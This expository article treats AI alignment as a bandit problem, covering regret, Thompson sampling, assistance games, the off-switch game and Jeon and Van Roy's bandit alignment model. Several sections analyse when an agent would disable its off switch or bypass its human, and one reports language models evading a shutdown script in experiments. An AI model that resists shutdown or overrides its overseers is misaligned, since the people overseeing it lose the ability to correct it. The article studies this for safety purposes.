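# AI alignment as a bandit problem: learning what humans want from costly feedback

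## Bandit problems and the question of what humans want

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial agents do what people want. People can seldom write down everything they want, so an agent has to learn part of it while working for them. One branch of alignment theory treats this as a problem of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The agent can gather information as it goes, and its score is the total value it produces for the people it serves, minus the losses its mistakes and questions cause them. The mathematics comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, which statisticians first studied with medical trials in mind.

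### Two slot machines

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several of them. Each pays out at its own unknown rate, and the gambler can learn about a machine's rate only by playing it. William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 and Herbert Robbins later gave it its modern form, according to the historical notes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

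*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the textbook version, which has K options ("arms") and T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round, the agent picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm's rewards are drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same throughout, whatever the agent picks. The agent sees only the reward from the arm it picked, so each choice provides both a reward and information about that arm.

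Suppose there are two arms. The left one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0; the right one pays 1 with probability 0.5. Someone who knew this would play left every time and collect about 600 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that tosses a coin each round collects about 550. The difference of 50 is the agent's regret, the total reward it lost compared with always taking the best arm. In symbols, with $\mu(a)$ for the average payoff of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the average payoff of the best arm and $a_t$ for the arm played in round $t$,

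$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

In the example each play of the right arm adds 0.1 to the regret and each play of the left arm adds nothing.

Some regret is unavoidable, since the agent has to try the worse arm to find out that it is worse. The important question is how total regret grows with the horizon T. The table compares the coin-tosser, who loses 0.05 every round, with an agent whose total regret equals the square root of T.

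| Rounds (T) | Regret of √T | Per round | Regret of 0.05 × T | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

Regret that grows like T ("linear" regret) counts as failure, because the agent's average loss per round never shrinks. If regret grows more slowly than T, it is "sublinear", and the average loss goes to zero. Growth like √T is about the best that any method can guarantee when the payoffs are least favourable. After n plays of an arm, the observed average is typically off by about 1/√n, so over T rounds an agent cannot reliably tell apart two arms whose payoffs differ by 1/√T. If it picks the worse arm for a good share of the rounds, it loses roughly T × 1/√T, which is √T. For a particular pair of arms with a clear gap, Slivkins shows that good methods do much better, with regret that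 grows only like the logarithm of T.

### Beliefs, and how one answer changes them

Many of the methods represent the agent's beliefs about an arm as a probability distribution, called the prior before the agent sees some evidence and the posterior after. The usual starting point is a uniform prior, under which every success rate x between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the mean is 1/2.

Now the agent plays the arm once and succeeds. If the arm's success rate is x, this had probability x, so Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by x and rescales it to give the density 2x. Rates near zero are now very unlikely, rates near one are about twice as likely as before, and the mean has moved from 1/2 to 2/3. If the next play fails, the mean returns to 1/2, but the distribution is narrower than the flat prior. The uniform prior and all these posteriors are beta distributions, and the agent can update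 them by counting successes and failures. After s successes and f failures, the mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

### Rules for exploring

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how a greedy agent, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated mean, can get stuck on a bad one. Suppose three arms have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent begins with the worst and wins twice. Its estimate for that arm is 3/4, while its estimates for the two untried arms are still 1/2. So it keeps playing the worst arm, the estimate settles near 0.7, and the agent never learns about the others.

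Explore-then-exploit is the simplest repair. The agent tries every arm a set number of times, then commits to the one that did best and stops learning. With the 0.6 and 0.5 arms and a hundred tries of each, it commits to the wrong arm about 8 per cent of the time. The mistake is permanent, so the expected loss stays at almost 0.008 per round and exceeds 7,000 over a million rounds. A longer horizon T therefore calls for more exploration. Slivkins shows that N rounds of exploration add at most about N to the regret, and the remaining error adds about T/√N. Balancing the two means exploring for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, and total regret then also grows like $T^{2/3}$, leaving logarithms aside. This is sublinear but worse than √T, and the agent must know T in advance.

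Better methods use the results so far to decide where to explore next. Russo and colleagues give an example for comparing them. An agent has tried arm 1 a thousand times and won 600 times, arm 2 a thousand times and won 400 times, and arm 3 only five times and won twice. The greedy rule picks arm 1 and will probably keep picking it forever, even though arm 3 might well be better and five tries are far too few to tell.

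An agent that uses upper confidence bounds scores each arm optimistically. It adds a margin to the arm's observed average, and it plays the arm with the highest total. In Slivkins's version the margin is √(2 ln T / n) for an arm with n plays. With a horizon T of 10,000, arm 1 scores about 0.74, arm 2 about 0.54 and arm 3 about 2.3, so the agent plays arm 3. (Arm 3 scores above 1 because five plays rule out almost no values of its true average.) The margin has to shrink as an arm is played more. Brunskill's *Lecture 10* (2026), from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, includes the case of an agent that adds a constant bonus of 5 to every arm. That agent is wildly optimistic but may still suffer linear regret, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking.

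In each round, Thompson sampling instead draws a success rate at random from the agent's posterior for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with exactly the probability that that arm is best, given the evidence so far. In the case above, those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Arm 3 gets a fair number of trials and arm 2 gets practically none, because almost nothing the agent could learn about arm 2 would make it the best choice. In ordinary bandit problems, both Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds achieve regret of about √T, again ignoring logarithms.

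Neither rule accounts for how much a given play would teach the agent. The standard measure of this is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that a person prefers tea or coffee. A truthful answer removes all of the uncertainty and so provides one bit of information. An answer that is right three times in four provides only about 0.19 bits, and a random answer provides none. Repeated feedback also becomes less informative. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, show that when an agent starts from a uniform prior on a success rate, the information in one more yes-or-no result is roughly inversely proportional to the number of results it already has. This information never reaches zero, so the agent can always learn more and must decide whether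 that justifies another play.

### Facts and values

Slivkins lists some applications of bandit methods and the reward in each: clicks for a news site, revenue for a shop, health outcomes for a medical trial. In each case somebody has already decided what counts as success and how to score it, while alignment theory starts without those decisions.

For example, an agent might choose one of two painkillers for a patient each day. On the mild drug, the patient is alert but in some pain nine days in ten, and drowsy but free of pain one day in ten. The strong drug reverses these odds. The environment parameter, φ, describes how likely each outcome is under each action, and the preference parameter, θ, describes how much the patient values each outcome. If an alert day is worth 0.7 to the patient and a drowsy day 0.3, the mild drug is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 a day on average, and the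 strong drug 0.34. If the patient's values are swapped, the strong drug is better.

An agent that knows φ perfectly and θ not at all can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses 0.32 in reward every day, and recording whether the patient was drowsy for another thousand days will not correct the guess. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent would eventually correct it because it sees its reward after each choice. Here the agent sees the outcome but not the reward. Jeon and Van Roy's model includes this hidden reward and adds a penalty for asking the human.

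The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in who can resolve them. An agent that has read the whole medical literature may know far more about φ than the patient or the doctor does, but greater capability doesn't give it the same direct access to θ. It might predict a good deal about θ from what other patients have chosen or written, but that evidence also came from people. The agent may therefore know the most about an action's consequences and still depend on someone who understands them much less well to learn whether they are good.

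It is also unclear what θ should stand for. In a guest talk printed with Brunskill's lecture, Wanheng Hu separates three readings of "what we really want": what a person intends, what the person prefers, and what is in the person's best interests. These can differ. A factory owner may intend an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, but want them only for the return on investment, which would be higher with another product. Preferences are easier to study than best interests because behaviour gives evidence about them, but infinitely many reward functions fit any finite record of behaviour. Hu argues that what is in a person's best interests is a philosophical question that no amount of data can settle. Most of the formal models take θ to be a person's preferences and assume there is a fact about what those preferences are. Many of the models also include only one human, so they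 leave out Hu's closing point that other people are affected too.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the first widely used formal statement of the problem. It describes a game between a human and a robot in a world whose state changes depending on what both of them do. At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ. Only the human sees θ, though both players know the prior over its possible values. In each step, both see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and together they aim to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The paper named this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, but "assistance game" is now the more common name. The robot's objective is always to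 maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In one case, the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples. If the robot had a uniform prior over the person's values and treated this choice as self-interested, it would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1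 in the second.

Fern and others had already described "hidden-goal" decision problems in 2014, in which an assistant has to work out what a person is trying to do, but they treated the person as part of the environment, with no reason to teach the assistant. Assistance games stayed very small for years afterwards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the computational difficulty of planning under uncertainty about the reward and the need for an accurate model of how people behave. In its game, an assistant helps to build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier work had fewer than 20. With the assistant's help, a simulated human needed an average of 158 building actions instead of 200, and the two together completed more of the house. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning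 Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theoretical framework.

Jeon and Van Roy object that the original game leaves only θ to discover, since both players know how the world responds to their actions. Later models can fill that gap within the framework, but a larger issue lies outside it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between human and machine, because if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it in. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the problem much more broadly. On his account, solving it means building superintelligent agents and safely getting the main benefits of what they can do, without losing control to systems that resist correction, deceive their designers or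 seek power that nobody meant them to have. Bandit models and assistance games address one part of this, finding the right objective. They assume that the agent will pursue the objective it is given, but whether a trained system will do so is a separate question.

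## The off-switch game: one decision under uncertainty about the human

The smallest assistance game contains a single decision. An agent is about to do something that affects a person who can switch it off, and it does not know whether the person would like the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. An agent with a fixed goal usually cannot achieve it once switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As Stuart Russell, a coauthor, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nate Soares and others had earlier tried to make agents "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. The best they could do was make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch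 Game* instead makes the agent unsure of its goal.

### Acting, waiting or switching off

The agent moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the agent off, for 0. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. As in any assistance game, the agent shares the human's payoff.

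Suppose the human always decides correctly and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so its average is at least as high as the average from acting or from switching off:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the agent assigns nonzero probability to both the action being good and the action being bad, even if it is nearly sure which.

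For example, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The extra 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents by stopping the action when it is worth −10.

The inequality is a case of a general result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an agent can learn some fact E before choosing among actions a, then

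$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid E] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

After learning E, the agent can still make the choice it would have made without knowing E, so free information cannot make it worse off on average.

All this depends on a link between the human's choice and U. If a faulty switch cut the power 40 per cent of the time regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent would do better to disable the switch. The same is true if the agent regards the human's interruptions as random, so it has a reason to wait only if it takes the human's decision as evidence about U.

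### A human who makes mistakes

If the human errs with probability e, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Waiting beats acting only when e is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the same kind of formula for any belief about U and for error rates that differ between good and bad actions.

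Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it ought to do, and the passenger is very unreliable. For less extreme cases they assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational and allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$. (In their notation a larger β means a less reliable person.) With β = 5, this person makes the wrong choice about 12 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake, and 45 per cent of the time when 1 is. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

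$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to U. The second is what the overrulings would cost if they were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a version of the game where the agent starts with a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, not when it was as unsure as possible. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

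### Fully updated deference

As the agent keeps learning, its confidence that the action is good will change from 60 per cent. The table shows what happens in the same example as that confidence rises.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting yields | Waiting yields | Waiting is better while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e < 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | e < 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e < 0.01 |

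When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, a person who answers correctly 98 times out of 100 is not reliable enough. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 10, with the gain still at 10, the same agent would wait for anyone who erred less than about a third of the time. An agent that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might ever make a mistake, whatever the stakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon likewise found in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that an agent facing a human of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

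Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) base an objection on this point, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The agent in the game has only three options, but a real agent might also be able to prevent the shutdown, keep studying what people want, and then act on what it has learned. In the worked example, an agent that could find out U for itself and then choose would expect 6, which is better than 6 − 10e if the human makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their model. An agent that expects to learn more later also has a reason to protect itself now.

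Scott Alexander set out the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it still doesn't know which colour they like. The agent asks, learns that they like red, and no longer needs them. It correctly resolved its uncertainty about human preferences, but only within a goal that was wrong from the start.

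One reply is that an agent with a correct prior stops deferring only when it should. If the agent is 99 per cent sure in each of 100 cases, and its confidence is accurate, it will make about one mistake by acting every time. If it always waits for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, the human will probably catch that mistake but will also block about five good actions, so the human is better off if the agent doesn't wait. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) concludes more generally that an agent with a perfect model of human preferences can always do better than one that obeys blindly.

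Russell made a similar argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander published. He wrote that the paperclip agent is completely certain of a terrible utility function, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips. If the prior were only slightly wrong, so that people still got 99.9 per cent of the possible value, he thought they would probably be far better off than if they relied on their own efforts. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, and that the agent should announce it and wait unless the action is certain to be harmless.

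Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on something far from human values by that point. A perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but if people had made an error in the rule, the agent wouldn't let them change it. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

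### Errors the agent cannot see

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an ordinary programming mistake could have this effect. In the paper's game, the human's preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ = 0 and −50 when θ = 1. There is a 10% chance that the agent has been programmed with a sign error and calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent then values the risky option at either 2 or 54, so it always chooses it over the safe one.

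Better knowledge of θ does not help, because the faulty agent prefers the risky option at either value. Ordering the agent to shut down does not help either, because it assigns a value of 0 to shutdown and at least 2 to continuing. In the 5 per cent of games where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The human never gains more than 2 in any game, so the average payoff is negative whatever the human does.

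The outcome improves if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders. The human can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the agent does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the agent can avoid the situation where the human can give the order. Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed agent shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the agent would otherwise have earned, the agent avoids the button whenever doing so brings even the slightest gain.

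Milli and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem: an agent obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about. They propose that the agent follow orders at first, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is an agent that cannot tell two actions apart. It therefore predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the worse action forever.

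Carey assumed the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50, and his argument doesn't need an estimate of how often real programmers make such mistakes. People want an off switch mainly in case they have got something else wrong, but the theorem guarantees deference only if they have got the prior and the form of the reward right. So the reply from correct priors is sound, but it gives little protection in the cases where people most need it. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. He thinks it could fit into an assistance game, provided the agent also has a slight incentive to keep it.

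### The other premises

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might refuse to defer even if its designers get the prior right. In his example, an assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The error could come from a noisy channel, but people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves, which is harder to fix.

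Good's theorem still holds here, because it applies to an agent that learns something and then chooses freely, whereas an agent that defers has to do what the human says. With ε at 2 per cent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to Alice and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So an agent may be willing to hear objections and still ignore them. Neth accepts that this is rational from Rob's point of view. He objects that the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, and choosing the right prior over those values may be just as hard.

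Good also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Neth points out that agents that follow other decision rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. This matters less in the basic game, because if the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible value of U, so a cautious agent would wait too. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting in the first worked example carries a 2 per cent risk of −10. An agent that cared only about the worst case would then switch itself off without asking, which is unhelpful but hardly dangerous.

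The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that a sensible agent would be, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Even a small doubt can keep the agent from asking. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99 per cent sure, and thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of misreading the human's answer and doing the opposite, expects 9.7 from asking and 9.8 from acting, so it doesn't ask even though the human is perfectly reliable. This problem would not arise if the human's answer controlled the power supply directly, because the agent would not have to interpret the answer.

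The game also has no penalty for asking questions. In the worked example, a correct answer is worth 4 to the agent when it is 60 per cent sure and only 0.1 when it is 99 per cent sure, so even a very small penalty would outweigh the benefit of asking once the agent is sure enough. With repeated choices, the agent has to weigh that penalty against everything it could do with the answer later. Shutting down after a bad proposal also loses the agent nothing in a single round, but over many rounds it loses every chance to propose something better.

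Like other assistance games, this one assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving an agent that goal as a difficult open problem, and offers a method of modifying goals that is meant to work for any original goal. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Experiments on such models therefore don't test the theorem directly, though they show how some trained systems respond to shutdown.

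*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive of these experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the results are weak evidence about cases where the shutdown request is clear and the stakes are catastrophic. That seems right, because the models had instructions to finish a task and little reason to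 think that the user would rather they stopped.

### When the human and the agent know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows and also knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an agent has obtained code that may do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

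| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This yields 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the human answers as before. The best plan therefore has the agent bypass the human half the time, even though they share the same payoff and the human makes no errors of reasoning.

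Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can safely defer every time to a human who knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Deference does not always increase as the human learns more. In a variant with three operating systems, the agent always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the best plan has the agent run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 even though the agent defers less, because the human's more precise answers are now most useful for the other type of code.

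Communication helps if there is enough of it. In the first file-deletion game, if the agent could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The effect of a limited channel is unpredictable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. Full communication would matter most, and be hardest to achieve, with an agent that knows far more than a person could take in.

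These plans maximise the shared payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, in which case an agent that bypasses people to maximise it could do harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a small set of separate utilities for safety and proves that they are enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the one-round game. Part of the design defines a switch as working if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the human answers "off". The designers would still have to write those utilities into the system correctly, and a sign error like Carey's could occur there too.

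## The bandit alignment problem: two unknowns and a price on questions

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and asking the human has no cost. In Jeon and Van Roy's bandit alignment problem, the agent also starts out unsure what a person wants, but it acts repeatedly, incurs a cost for every question, and is also unsure about the world. The problem builds on the hidden-utility bandit, an earlier model in which the agent also chooses whom to ask.

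### What the agent sees and what it earns

In each round the agent picks one action, either an environment action or a query. After an environment action, it sees an outcome whose probability depends on φ. A query asks the human a question, and the agent sees an answer whose probability depends on θ rather than φ, so the human can answer without knowing how the world works. Every action also earns a reward that depends on the action, the outcome or answer, and θ, but the agent never sees it. Queries earn a negative reward, which represents the human's time and trouble.

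The agent's goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. Its regret is still the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action for the true φ and θ, but here that loss is averaged over all the worlds and people that the agent's prior allows.

Jeon and Van Roy offer the model as an alternative to the assistance game. One of their two criticisms of that game is that both players know from the start how the world works, whereas a superintelligent agent ought to discover things that no human knows.

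The other criticism concerns methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state stays hidden. Jeon and Van Roy think this leads researchers to consider only POMDP solvers, which work badly on large problems. They point out that an ordinary bandit problem is also a POMDP, yet practitioners rarely solve it as one. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with bandits whose rewards the agent sees only if it accepts a penalty. Solving such a problem exactly for K yes-or-no arms and n rounds takes on the order of $n^{2K}$ steps, which is $10^{96}$ for 16 arms and 1,000 rounds.

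Approximate planning has done better since then. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, assistants trained with PPO, a standard learning method that doesn't plan ahead, built at most about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero, which searches ahead using its predictions of the person's actions and the rewards, built 27 per cent. The second criticism now looks too strong. The first still applies to that game, because the assistant had to work out the design of the house but not how the game world works.

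Jeon and Van Roy also give up the ability to model teaching. The human in their model answers each question with fixed probabilities rather than choosing answers to reach a goal, and so has no reason to teach, unlike the person with the paperclips and staples.

### A bandit with a question for every arm

Most of the paper's results concern one simple case, the beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem. There are N arms, and arm i produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_i$ and outcome 0 otherwise. Each arm has its own question, which the human answers "1" with probability $\theta_i$ and "0" otherwise. The agent starts with a uniform prior on every one of these 2N numbers and treats them as independent. Asking earns −1. Playing arm i earns $\theta_i$ if the outcome is 1 and $1-\theta_i$ if it is 0, so its mean reward is

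$$\phi_i\theta_i + (1-\phi_i)(1-\theta_i).$$

| How often outcome 1 happens (φ) | How much the human likes outcome 1 (θ) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Reward is high when the outcome that usually happens is the one the human likes. The painkiller example used the same formula, with φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.7 for the mild drug, but one θ covered both drugs. Here, an answer about one arm gives the agent no information about the others. Jeon and Van Roy chose this reward function, which they don't claim is realistic, because it is simple and still forces the agent to explore the world, learn about the person and earn reward all at once.

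The formula can also be written as

$$\tfrac12 + 2\left(\phi_i-\tfrac12\right)\left(\theta_i-\tfrac12\right),$$

which makes it plain that knowing one of the two numbers is useless without the other. If the agent's estimate of either φ or θ is 1/2, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever the other one is.

Suppose the agent has played one arm once and seen outcome 1, which moves its estimate of that arm's φ to 2/3, and it now asks about the arm. If the answer is "1", its estimate of θ also rises to 2/3, and the arm's expected reward becomes 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.556. If the answer is "0", the arm's expected reward drops to 0.444, and the agent can switch to another arm, which is worth 0.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected reward by 1/36 per round. The agent loses 1.5 by asking, because it gets −1 in that round instead of 0.5, and it recovers this loss after 54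 rounds even if it learns nothing more. Asking is therefore worthwhile over a long horizon, although it is the worst action for the round itself.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Asking a question always gives a reward of −1 and pulling an arm never gives less than 0, so the probability that asking is the best action is zero. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, so it never asks. Upper confidence bound algorithms fail in the same way, because even the most optimistic estimate of a question's reward is −1.

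An agent that never asks questions therefore has linear regret. It sees evidence only about φ, so its estimate of every $\theta_i$ stays at 1/2. The expected reward of every arm also stays at 1/2, however much the agent learns about outcomes, and it does no better than picking arms at random. Someone who knew φ and θ would choose the best arm, which has a mean reward of about 0.804 on average when there are 16 arms. The agent so loses about 0.304 per round, or about 304,000 over a million rounds.

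Jeon and Van Roy reach the same conclusion using a lemma that Thompson sampling picks every arm with equal probability at all times. This is true before the agent has seen any outcomes, and always true with two arms, but false in general. For example, if the first of three arms has produced 1 and 0 equally often over thousands of plays, its φ is close to 1/2, so its reward is close to 1/2 whatever the human likes. It is the best arm only if both of the others are worth less than 1/2, which has a probability of 1/4, so Thompson sampling plays it a quarter of the time rather than a third. The error does not affect the theorem, because until the agent asks a question, all arms have the same expected reward and it doesn't matter which ones it plays.

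This weakness was known before this model. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a bandit in which one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An extra action gives a reward of at most 1/2, and the exact amount reveals which arm is the good one. Since the extra action can never be the best, Thompson sampling never picks it and tries the arms one by one. With 100 arms, it tries 49.5 bad ones on average before it finds the good one, while playing the extra action once would have identified it.

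Krueger and colleagues had also noticed the problem for paid observations, in work first presented in 2016. Paying to see a reward is always worse, for that round, than taking the same action without paying, so an agent can't use Thompson sampling or optimism to decide when to pay. Valuing one observation at a time doesn't work either, because a single result seldom changes which arm looks best, so the agent stops paying too early. They proposed estimating how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's preferred arm, and paying only if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best competing rule, but it held up better than the others when the price changed from 2 to 50.

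### Asking for ever

If the agent is made to ask on a schedule, which is an obvious repair, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Jeon and Van Roy prove that if an agent has at least a probability δ of asking in every stretch of τ rounds, its regret is at least δT/τ, because each question adds at least 1. With 16 arms, each question adds about 1.8, since the agent gives up about 0.8 in reward and loses another 1 for asking. An agent that asks once every 1,000 rounds will lose about 1,800 on questions over a million rounds and another 1,800 over the next million, long after the answers have stopped being useful.

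The same is true of trying every action at a fixed rate, as an "epsilon-greedy" agent does by acting at random in a small share of rounds. If each of the 32 actions has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of selection in every round, the agent keeps losing about 0.029 per round on questions and 0.005 per round on inferior arms indefinitely.

These results concern the very long run. A loss of 0.0018 per round is small if the agent otherwise plays the best arm, and over a few thousand rounds it matters much less than the choice of arm. The proofs also rule out only a fixed rate of asking. If an agent asks at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the total cost of its questions grows only logarithmically with T, but it may not ask often enough to find the best arm.

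### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

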